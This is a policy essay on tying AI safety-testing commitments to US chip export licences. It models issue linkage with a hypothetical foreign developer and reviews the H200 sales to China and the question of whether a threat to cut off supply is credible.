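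RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. According to RANE, this made the White House worry about Chinese access to the model. By late July, The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) was calling the curbs brief. It reported that Jacob Helberg, the architect of the US-led Pax Silica technology partnership, said they were meant to keep infrastructure safe.

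The order was formally a security measure, because it dealt with who could use the models, but it came closer to a safety commitment than any published chip condition has. A weakness in a model's safeguards reportedly prompted the order, which led a developer to withdraw the model. The Seoul signatories promised to do the same if they could not make a model safe enough. However, a commitment sets out in advance what a developer must do, whereas an order issued after launch gives other developers a reason to fix known jailbreaks but little idea of how much testing would be enough.

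The order's legal basis also seems stronger in some cases than in others. Letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work with the source code fits the Act's definition of an export well. A customer in Paris who types a question and gets an answer receives no code, and under BIS's older advice on hosted software, that was not an export. The November rule did not settle the matter. It removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and, as Holland & Knight note, a related rule that extended the control to some models made abroad.

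In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A developer that could do so reliably could obey a similar order and keep its American customers. That would weaken this kind of control as a safety measure, because Americans could still get any dangerous help the model would have given foreigners.

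In July, MacCarthy (2026) went further in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describing a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials use export controls to decide whether a model is available to the public, only to approved users, or to nobody. If he is right, the government can already restrain American developers without restricting their chips. He also warns that foreign governments have learned that an American model might disappear overnight for reasons Washington does not disclose. They could conclude the same about chips.

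### Would the supplier ask more of others than of its own companies?

If BIS required Tarn to test its models as a condition of receiving chips, Tarn's government could complain that Alder gets the same chips without promising to test. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the condition requires and what American law requires of Alder.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a poor defence because it is voluntary. If BIS copied the accord's terms on internal controls and outside auditors into Tarn's licence, those terms would bind Tarn but not the American signatories, and Alder might not have signed the accord.

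State laws are a better one, because they are binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. If BIS asked Tarn only to publish a framework and follow it, it would be asking for roughly what California already requires of large developers. But California lets developers set their own thresholds, so a condition that set Tarn's thresholds, or required an outside body to approve each release, would go further. MacCarthy favours reviewing models before release for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and mentions a House bill that takes this general approach but, as a draft, does not bind Alder.

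The best reply to Tarn's government is that the United States has other ways to deal with Alder. It can investigate Alder, take it to court or pass a law that binds it next year. It can also act quickly, as it did with the order to Anthropic, which took effect within hours. It has much less power over a company in Malaysia, especially once the chips have arrived, so it has to get the company's promises before the sale. On this view, Tarn and Alder face different methods of enforcement because they are in different places, which need not be unfair.

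This is a good reason to use a licence condition, but it doesn't justify a stricter standard. Washington could stop Alder in an emergency, but that doesn't mean Alder has to test anything in ordinary times. It would be fairer to hold Tarn to the duties that American law already places on large developers, and to raise both sets of duties together. Some American companies might accept this. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The other way to meet the complaint is an agreement that also binds the supplier.

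### The trade-law question

Tarn's government could also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids members to restrict exports through licences or to favour one member over another. Article XXI makes an exception for action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in cases such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each member decides for itself whether its action qualifies, but a WTO panel held in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) that panels may check whether such an emergency exists.

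A condition that keeps chips from a rival's army fits this exception fairly well. Careless testing by a company in a friendly country is harder to describe as an emergency in international relations. The United States might have to fall back on Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life but forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries. Its case would then be weaker because Alder does not face the same requirement. Even if Tarn's government won, it might gain little. The WTO's appeal body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a state that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

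## Why might linking two issues make a promise more reliable?

No court can force a state to keep most of its international promises, so governments and companies tend to keep a promise only while doing so is worth more to them than breaking it. Linking two issues could make an agreement possible when the parties could not agree on either issue alone. It could also give them a stronger reason to keep the agreement afterwards.

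*The scope of international agreements*, a master's dissertation (Vaaßen, 2022), summarises three kinds of issue linkage that the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished in 2016. Negotiation linkage means bargaining over two issues together. Enforcement linkage means answering a breach on one issue with penalties on the other. Participation linkage means penalising a state on one issue because it stays out of an agreement on another. A chip licence that includes a safety commitment could involve all three. The supplier would bargain over chips and testing together, cut off a company that promised to test and then didn't, and refuse chips to one that would not promise.

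### Trading across issues

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) applied the economics of exchange to diplomacy. Two people trade when each values what they get more than what they give up, and two governments can exchange policies for the same reason.

Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical foreign developer, would gain 5 from a supply of chips. The supplier state would lose 2 by allowing the sale, because the risk that the chips reach a barred company outweighs the revenue. If Tarn tested its models, it would lose 3 and the supplier would gain 4. Neither promise is attractive on its own to the side making it, but if they trade one for the other, each side gains 2.

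The trade depends on the two sides valuing the issues differently. If the supplier valued Tarn's testing at only 1, it would lose from the exchange and refuse it. Money could also take the place of testing, because a supplier that accepts payment has less need to ask for anything else. Vaaßen notes that Tollison and Willett had in mind negotiations in which the parties cannot pay each other, but the United States has shown that it can take payment for chip exports, first with its share of Nvidia's H20 revenue and then with the tariff on the H200.

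Anything else the supplier demands also reduces how much testing it can ask for. The chips are worth 5 to Tarn, so Tarn will not accept conditions that cost it more than 5 in total. If testing costs Tarn 3 and an investment the supplier wants costs it another 3, the total is 6 and the supplier has to choose between them. In the Gulf, the published terms cover security, reporting and investment, which leaves less room for a costly safety commitment than the value of the chips alone would suggest.

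An exchange like this explains why Tarn might sign, but not why it would still be testing a year later, when the chips are already in its data centre.

### The enforcement condition

Suppose that Tarn and the supplier deal with each other year after year. If Tarn breaks a promise, it makes a one-time gain, *g*. From the following year the supplier stops cooperating for good, which costs Tarn *l* every year. Tarn cares less about the future than about the present, so it counts a loss next year at only a fraction, δ, of the same loss today. It counts a loss the year after at δ², and so on. The total cost of cheating is *l*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to *l*·δ/(1 − δ). Tarn keeps its promise if

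*g* ≤ *l*·δ/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.8, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 4, so a permanent loss of 1 a year weighs as much as a loss of 4 today.

Tarn might cheat on the chip trade by renting chips to a barred company. This would gain it 2 once, but it would lose 2 a year if it lost its chip supply. Tarn might cheat on safety by skipping the tests to release a model early, which would gain it 6. If the supplier responded only by withholding its own test results, Tarn would lose just 1 a year. These numbers are illustrative.

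| Promise | Gain from cheating (*g*) | Yearly loss (*l*) | Total loss (4 × *l*) | Does Tarn keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip trade alone | 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Safety alone | 6 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Both, linked | 8 | 3 | 12 | Yes |

For the safety promise alone, the loss from being punished is 2 less than the gain from cheating, so Tarn would break it. For the chip trade, the loss exceeds the gain by 6. If the supplier responds to any breach by ending cooperation on both issues, the surplus on chips covers the shortfall on safety. Tarn was tempted only by the gain of 6 from cheating on safety, but the last row uses the combined gain of 8 because a party that expects punishment on both issues may as well cheat on both, as Limão (2002) explains in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*.

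The chip promise holds on its own if δ is at least 0.5, and the safety promise holds on its own if δ is at least about 0.86. When the two are linked, both hold if δ is at least about 0.73. Linkage therefore makes the safety promise hold when it otherwise wouldn't only if Tarn's δ lies between 0.73 and 0.86. A more patient Tarn would test even without linkage, and a less patient one would break both linked promises.

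Limão calculates δ by multiplying patience by the probability that the parties will still be dealing with each other in the next period. If Tarn values next year at 0.9 of this year and sees a 90 per cent chance that the supply will continue, δ is 0.81 and the link works. If Tarn thinks there is a one-in-four chance each year that the supplier will cut it off whatever it does, δ falls to about 0.68 and the link fails. BIS can revoke a licence even when nobody has broken a rule. This power lets Washington react to events, but a buyer who expects to lose the chips anyway has less reason to behave well to keep them.

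The same condition applies to the supplier. Once Tarn has done a year of testing, the supplier might be tempted to hold back the next shipment and ask for more. It will resist only if it would lose enough by ending the arrangement, for example in sales or in Tarn's cooperation on security. In a one-state design, only these losses keep the supplier to its side of the bargain. In a reciprocal agreement, the supplier would also make safety promises, and the chip trade could help enforce those too, provided that losing the trade would hurt the supplier as well.

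### Where the spare deterrence comes from

The reasoning about enforcement comes from research on price-fixing. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies when firms that compete in several markets find it easier to keep prices high. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates the argument with two firms that sell the same product and share the profits. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market for one period, but a price war then leaves both with no profit. The firms can keep the price high if they value profit in the next period at least half as much as profit now, which means a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5.

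Thomas then adds a second market in which the firms discount each period by δ² instead of δ, as they would if customers there bought half as often. Retaliation there takes longer to reduce profits, so collusion requires a δ of at least 0.707. If a price cut in either market starts a price war in both, a δ of 0.618 is enough to sustain collusion in both. Two firms with a δ of 0.65 could not collude in the slower market alone, but they can do so by threatening each other with a price war in the faster one.

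Linking works only because the markets differ. Neubauer (1999) points out that if firms and markets are identical, linking the markets does not make collusion any easier. Tarn's ratio of *g* to *l* is 1 on chips and 6 on safety. Linking the two issues gives a ratio of 8/3, which is low enough. Two issues that each had a ratio of 6 would still have a ratio of 6 when linked.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, found that linking separate issues helps governments keep agreements because spare enforcement power on one issue can be used to enforce another. The WTO already allows some linkage. A member that violates intellectual-property rules can face import barriers, and Limão notes that Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual-property obligations to the European Union in a dispute over bananas.

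However, spare deterrence may have other uses. In Limão's model, two governments decide how far to lower tariffs and how heavily to tax pollution, and they would like to go further on both than they can enforce. If the two policies do not affect each other and tariffs are easier to enforce, linking them leads to higher pollution taxes but also higher tariffs than without the link. Limão cites a laboratory study by Phillips and Mason (1992) in which linking two markets similarly increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

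A chip supplier could face the same trade-off between safety and security. Suppose it tightens the rules on Tarn's customers, and barred companies would pay enough for computing power to raise Tarn's gain from cheating on the chip trade from 2 to 7. The chip promise still holds on its own, because Tarn would lose 8 by cheating. But if the supplier adds the testing promise, Tarn could gain 13 by cheating on both and would lose only 12. The supplier would then have to either relax the customer rules or ask for less testing.

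This matters because the United States already uses the threat of refusing licences to prevent diversion, most recently in the remote access rule. Nobody has measured how much deterrence is left for other commitments. If there is little, an official whose main concern is China's access to chips has a good reason to oppose adding a safety commitment, even one the official thinks is worthwhile in itself.

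Linkage can also create new deterrence if the issues affect each other. In Limão's example, a tariff on cars and a pollution tax on making them both change the price of cars, so a government that cheats on the two together may gain less than it would from cheating on each separately. He finds that this requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care enough about it, and domestic industries without the influence to override that concern. He thinks this effect is unlikely for poor countries that give pollution little weight.

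Spagnolo finds extra deterrence when issues are substitutes and less when they are complements, while Limão finds extra deterrence when policies are complements. These results appear to be opposite because the two are describing different things. Spagnolo treats each issue as having its own payoff and asks how a government values the payoffs together. Limão's policies act on the same market, so their payoffs cannot be separated, and a government cheats by raising one policy and lowering the other. For both, linkage creates deterrence if a government gains less from cheating on everything at once than from the separate gains added together, or if losing everything at once is worse for it than the separate losses added together.

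The connection between chips and safety seems to reduce both what Tarn would gain by cheating and what it would lose. If Tarn rents its chips to a barred company, it has fewer left for rushing out its own model, so cheating on both issues might gain it 7 instead of 8. But without new chips, Tarn would have less use for the supplier's test results, so it might lose 2.5 a year instead of 3. With these numbers the link would still hold, because Tarn's total loss of 10 would exceed its gain of 7.

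### Offers and threats

Tollison and Willett observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day came from states trying to use power in one area to get their way in another. This differs from an exchange that benefits both sides. The same licence condition could be a use of power or a mutually beneficial exchange, depending on what the buyer had before.

In the earlier example, chips add 5 to Tarn's payoff and testing subtracts 3. If Tarn has no chips and the supplier offers them in return for testing, accepting leaves Tarn 2 better off. If Tarn is already buying chips freely and the supplier threatens to stop selling them unless Tarn tests, agreeing leaves Tarn 3 worse off than before. In both cases Tarn does better by 2 if it agrees than if it refuses, so it would accept both if it considered only the immediate payoff.

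In practice, Tarn would probably react differently to a threat than to an offer. Its government can present a new supply of chips as a success, but it would have to defend accepting a new condition on its existing supply, which would look like a concession to foreign pressure. Giving in to a threat may also invite another one, because the supplier can threaten to withhold the same chips next year for a different reason. Tarn may therefore refuse now, even at a loss, to discourage later demands. If it does give in, it may do as little testing as it can, which would matter a great deal if the supplier has trouble checking.

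The supplier also faces different consequences from offers and threats. If Tarn accepts an offer, the supplier has to deliver the chips. With a threat, it loses something when Tarn refuses, because it then has to give up the sale or back down. A supplier that expects a threat to work therefore expects to lose little by making it, which gives buyers reason to doubt the threat.

In the chip trade, the two sides can disagree about whether a condition is a threat or an offer. A French company that usually needs no licence would see a new testing requirement as a threat. A Chinese company offered the H200 in January 2026 had until then faced a presumption of refusal, so the conditions came with a better chance of buying the chip. For a Malaysian company in 2027, the answer depends on the starting point. Washington could describe chips in return for testing as an offer, since a licence is now required,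 but the company could reply that Washington had only just introduced that requirement.

A supplier can also set the starting point for a negotiation by first cutting off sales. The United States stopped H20 chip sales to China, then allowed them again and took a share of the revenue. Buyers who saw this may suspect that the supplier will one day withdraw what it offers now and demand something in return for restoring it.

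It would therefore make sense to attach safety commitments to supplies that a buyer does not yet have, such as a larger allowance or a new generation of chips. Similarly, under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country could double its cap by making a security arrangement with Washington. The advantage may not last long, though, because frontier developers need new chips every few years, and a buyer that has received three generations will probably expect the fourth.

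### When linkage fails or does harm

Linkage can destroy an arrangement that would have worked alone. If δ is 0.6 and the other numbers in the table stay the same, the multiplier is 1.5. Tarn still keeps the chip promise by itself, because breaking it would gain 2 and lose 3. With the promises linked, breaking both would gain 8 and lose 4.5, so Tarn breaks both. Limão proves that linkage never leaves the governments in his model worse off, but those governments can choose a less ambitious agreement, including the one they would have made without linkage. A rule that forbids any sale without testing removes that option. Outside supply would make the problem worse by reducing what Tarn loses when the supplier cuts it off.

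Linking issues also makes mistakes more damaging. Thomas gives an example with two markets, each of which has a one-in-four chance of a slump that looks to one firm as though its rival has cheated. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation has a 9 in 16 chance of surviving in both, a 6 in 16 chance of surviving in just one, and a 1 in 16 chance of collapsing in both. If a slump in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance of total collapse rises to 7 in 16. Similarly, an honest delay in reporting a safety test result could end a chip trade in which nobody had done anything wrong.

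Thomas calls this strategy too simple. The parties could respond more mildly to a single bad sign, but that doesn't always solve the problem. He finds that linking a market both firms can observe perfectly with one they can't may bring no benefit, and that when false alarms are frequent, the firms do better to keep the markets separate. This is a warning for chip licences, because chip deliveries are much easier to observe than the quality of a company's safety testing. How well a supplier can check that testing is a separate question.

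A change of government can have the same effect as a dispute. Vaaßen describes a model by Van Long and colleagues (2022) in which a country cannot leave only part of a linked agreement. Suppose that a new government in Tarn's country values the chips at 2 a year and the safety rules at −3. It would leave a separate safety agreement and keep buying chips, but if the two agreements were linked it would leave both. If it valued the chips at 5, it would stay in both, and the link would have kept the safety rules in place. Van Long and colleagues find that governments deciding in advance prefer linkage only under specific conditions. Vaaßen extends their model and finds linkage even less likely when the same shock, such as a general turn against trade, can hit both countries.

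Linked agreements are also harder to negotiate. Early work on linkage warned of higher transaction costs, as Carraro and Marchiori note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004). Vaaßen cites a count by Horn and Mavroidis in which two countries with two options each on an issue have four combinations to consider, and sixteen when there are two issues. The negotiators may also know one subject much better than the other. Export officials are used to judging whether a buyer will divert chips, but they may know little about whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge is any good.

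Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, models states as first bargaining over which deal to make and then enforcing it. Linkage can make the bargaining harder even while it helps with enforcement. If both sides expect a linked agreement to last for years, each has more to gain from holding out for better terms at the start. Tarn and the supplier might both prefer any agreement to none and still spend a year arguing over whether Tarn must test for two months or four, while Tarn trains models without any commitment.

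Among several states, requiring linkage can have different effects from merely allowing it. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, compare the two in a model of three identical countries that trade with each other and share pollution. Under what they call a tie-in, countries that cooperate on one issue must also cooperate on the other. The model assumes countries keep the agreements they sign, so it covers participation but not compliance.

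In one of their cases, the tie-in prevents free-riding. Each country gets a payoff of 0.722 if all three cooperate on trade and pollution. Without a tie-in, one country can raise its payoff to 0.742 by leaving the pollution agreement while staying in the trade agreement, and the other two can do no better than carry on. With a tie-in, it would have to leave the trade agreement too, which would lower its payoff to 0.642, so it stays in both.

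In another case, trade matters less and the tie-in has the opposite effect. Full cooperation gives each country 0.907. A country that leaves everything gets 0.923 if the other two go on limiting pollution. Without a tie-in, those two would respond by dropping their pollution agreement and keeping their trade agreement, which gives them 0.868 each and the country that left only 0.859. Knowing this, the country does not leave. With a tie-in, the other two can only keep both agreements, for 0.866 each, or give up both, for 0.863. They keep both, so the country that left gets 0.923, more than it would get by cooperating.

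Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of two parameters, the importance of imports and how damage grows with pollution. The tie-in made a difference in 37 per cent of them, or about seventy. In roughly seven of those it broke up an agreement that would otherwise have been stable, and in the rest it made an unstable one stable. These figures count model settings, so they don't measure how often a tie-in would help in the real world. In the model, tie-ins tended to help when the pollution problem was small compared with the gains from trade, and Conconi and Perroni think they are more likely to hinder agreement on an issue as large as climate change.

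By that reasoning, chip access could more easily support modest safety commitments than drastic ones. Publishing a safety framework or running a few weeks of tests is a small burden for a developer compared with losing its chips. Keeping a promise to halt development at a danger threshold could mean losing its place at the frontier, and a government might leave the whole arrangement rather than accept that for its leading company.

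Even a well-designed link among several states may require them to act together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, examine agreements that tie trade to a good that everyone shares, such as a stable climate. They argue that linkage is at best a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, may find it worthwhile to require safety testing if they expect the other chip suppliers to do the same, but they would lose customers by requiring it while the others sold without conditions.

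## Can one supplier state make the threat of refusal credible?

Losing access to American chips would badly hurt most foreign developers, because no other country sells comparable ones in quantity. But buyers may doubt the threat, having watched the United States ban a chip in April 2025 and allow it again in July. Some may not give in even if they believe it. When the United States offered China a better chip on conditions, Beijing kept most of the supply out of the country. A single state can probably make the threat work on a company like Tarn, at least for some years, but the United States has had little success with China, even on terms much milder than safety testing.

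### Where the leverage comes from

Nvidia designs the chips that many frontier developers want, but factories in Taiwan make them, so a chip could go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under US law. It covers items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in factories that depend on equipment derived from that technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, so the rule reaches almost any chip that Tarn might want. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach.

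The United States still needs some help from other countries. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls, told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept China away from the most advanced chipmaking. He complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China other chipmaking tools, along with parts and servicing. Those sales don't give Tarn another supplier today, but they could help China become one.

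For now China makes few AI chips. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that in 2026 it will produce about 2 per cent as much computing power as US firms. He favours tighter controls, so his figure is worth comparing with others. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would then be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extreme of Epoch's range. The estimates are roughly consistent, since Nvidia's output is only part of the American total.

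Epoch thinks Huawei's AI chip production is now limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The outlook for making the processors themselves is more optimistic. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that China could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of these this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

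Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the related 950PR between the H100 and the H200. The two comparisons probably differ because of the number format, since the Ascend 950 is about as fast on 4-bit numbers as the H100 is on 8-bit ones. Huawei's software is also less mature. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

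These shares are for whole industries, and a single buyer's position could be different. If an Ascend 950DT does half the work of an H100, Tarn would need 60,000 of them to replace its 30,000 H100s. That is only 4 per cent of the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. Beijing could supply one favoured foreign company, although Winter-Levy thought in 2024 that China was unlikely to export chips while it was short of them at home.

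### How outside supply weakens the threat

In the running example, Tarn gains 8 by breaking both its promises, and a permanent loss of 1 a year is equivalent to a loss of 4 today. Let *s* be the share of the lost chips that Tarn can replace from outside supply. If Tarn is cut off, it then loses 2(1 − *s*) a year in chips instead of 2.

The example also assumed that Tarn would lose 1 a year because the supplier would stop sharing its own test results. Tarn can lose these only if the supplier has promised to share them. If the supplier makes no safety promise, Tarn's yearly loss is just 2(1 − *s*), and it keeps its promises if

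8 ≤ 4 × 2(1 − *s*).

This is true only when *s* is zero. If both sides have safety obligations, the yearly loss is 2(1 − *s*) + 1, and the condition becomes

8 ≤ 4 × [2(1 − *s*) + 1] = 12 − 8*s*,

which holds as long as *s* is no more than 0.5.

| Share of lost chips replaced (*s*) | Tarn's total loss if only Tarn makes safety promises | Tarn's total loss if both sides make them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 |
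| 0.25 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 6 |

Tarn keeps its promises when the loss is at least 8. With these numbers, a supplier that promises nothing on safety can make Tarn keep its promises only if Tarn can't get any chips elsewhere, but a supplier that shares its results can do so even if Tarn can replace half its chips.

The one-sided bargain looks better if the supplier asks for less. If skipping the tests gained Tarn 3 instead of 6, breaking both promises would gain it 5, and the one-sided bargain would survive until outside supply replaced three-eighths of the chips. The mutual bargain is stronger only if Tarn values the safety test results the supplier offers. Otherwise, the extra loss of 1 disappears and the two columns are the same.

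### What China did when it could buy the H200

Beijing was already steering its companies away from Nvidia when President Trump said in December 2025 that China could buy the H200. In the preceding months, officials had discouraged and sometimes banned leading firms from using the weaker H20, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Even so, Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) reports that the two companies asked Nvidia about large orders almost immediately after Trump's announcement, because no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training.

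Chinese officials held emergency meetings, and one proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), but Feith says none had arrived as of April. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run finished models on Chinese chips where possible.

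CNA reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more awaited Beijing's import approval in Hong Kong. An H200 has roughly the same peak computing power as an H100, so that stockpile has about two-thirds of the computing power of the chips Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but gave no reason.

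Beijing objected to depending on the United States at all. The American conditions don't seem to have caused the refusal. They concerned security, volume and American supply, and the buyers were keen to accept them. A safety commitment would not remove Beijing's objection and might add to it, because it would give a foreign government a say in how Chinese companies develop their models.

Those who favour pressure can point out that refusing was expensive. According to CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Feith also suggests that some in Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, or already getting them through smuggling, foreign purchases and remote access. He cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about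 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. On this account, Beijing could refuse because *s* was high, and refusing would be harder if the United States closed these other routes.

Washington has begun to close one of these routes with its remote access rule, but some of the outside supply is legal. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list prices. A buyer who refuses the conditions on one American chip can buy another that has none.

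McGuire thinks closing the remaining loopholes could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and that China would then have a reason to bargain seriously. That is possible, but the H200 episode gives it little support, because Beijing was already behind and short of chips, and it responded by protecting its own industry.

### Do controls make themselves obsolete?

MacCarthy argues that export controls speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. If he is right, a supplier that uses its leverage now will face a higher *s* the next time. Epoch describes one way this could happen. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips move more of their work to Huawei's, and the problems they run into help Huawei improve its software and hardware. Epoch thinks this process has only just started and says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

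Chinese chipmakers have gained customers at home, but a company can win more of the available orders while its products fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centres to buy domestic ones, but puts their technology five to ten years behind. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to have about half the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

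Feith rejects the self-sufficiency argument. He notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and says its drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip rules. The H200 case supports him, since Beijing kept protecting Huawei when Washington relaxed its policy. It also undercuts the argument by David Sacks and others in the Trump administration that selling chips to China would discourage Huawei, because chips stuck in Hong Kong displace few of Huawei's sales.

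Controls probably make China somewhat more determined but reduce what it can achieve for the money. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. On optimistic assumptions about memory, though, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. China would still be well behind in total, but it could have enough chips to supply foreign buyers the size of Tarn. A single state's leverage over such buyers may therefore last only a few more years.

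Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware matters less than it used to because developers can also make models more capable through better algorithms and more efficient designs. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors did. It also argues that smaller models become more valuable as people find uses for them.

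The evidence from training frontier models, however, suggests that better algorithms cannot replace chips. In the Business Day report, a manager at a Chinese cloud company says that the leading Chinese models still rely on Nvidia for training. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank fellow, cites the White House in saying that the developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Chinese companies would hardly go to such trouble and pay such prices if algorithms were enough. Better algorithms also help developers that have more chips.

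For safety commitments, however, Chatham House has a good point. If developers learn to reach a given level of capability with a tenth of the computing power, a model that once needed Tarn's 30,000 chips will need 3,000. A condition on large chip orders will still cover the most advanced models, but other companies will be able to train a model just as dangerous as last year's without placing a large order. The supplier would have to keep lowering the order size that triggers the condition, and each reduction would bring more buyers under it.

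### Would Washington carry out the threat?

Tarn may doubt that the United States would cut it off. If it puts the probability at *q*, its expected yearly loss of chips is 2*q*(1 − *s*). Suppose that both sides have safety obligations, and that the supplier would always stop sharing its test results after a breach, because it would lose no sales by doing so. Tarn then keeps both promises if *q*(1 − *s*) is at least 0.5. This means *q* must be at least one-half if Tarn has no outside supply, and at least two-thirds if it could replace a quarter of the chips. The promise not to rent chips to barred companies, taken alone, requires *q*(1 − *s*) to be only 0.25, so the threat may prevent diversion even when it is too weak to get models tested.

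The obvious reason to doubt the threat is that carrying it out would lose sales for the state's own chip companies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. If Nvidia's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level of $115.8 billion, that would be about 10 to 13 per cent of its annual total. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rules would not reduce revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the shortage helps the supplier because buyers have nowhere else to go and the seller can easily replace them, but a glut of chips would remove both advantages.

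Chip companies also lobby against export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, had successfully pressed the administration to relax its controls. Nvidia lobbied against the remote access rule too, but lost, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). By then Huang had resigned during a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials suspect of passing chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Fedasiuk says the scandal greatly affected the government's willingness to act. Scandal is a poor basis for a lasting threat, because Tarn could break a promise without causing one.

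The administration is also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, though BIS issued it and has to enforce it, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, of resisting tougher limits. President Trump replied that Lutnick had been trying to avoid harming relations with China, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks Beijing's best option is to work with Trump and the friendlier parts of his team to stop further controls. So a buyer with enough political influence can try to get a threat withdrawn instead of complying.

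Beijing has had some success before in threatening to retaliate against export controls. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) automatically extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Six weeks later, after Beijing had threatened to retaliate, BIS suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

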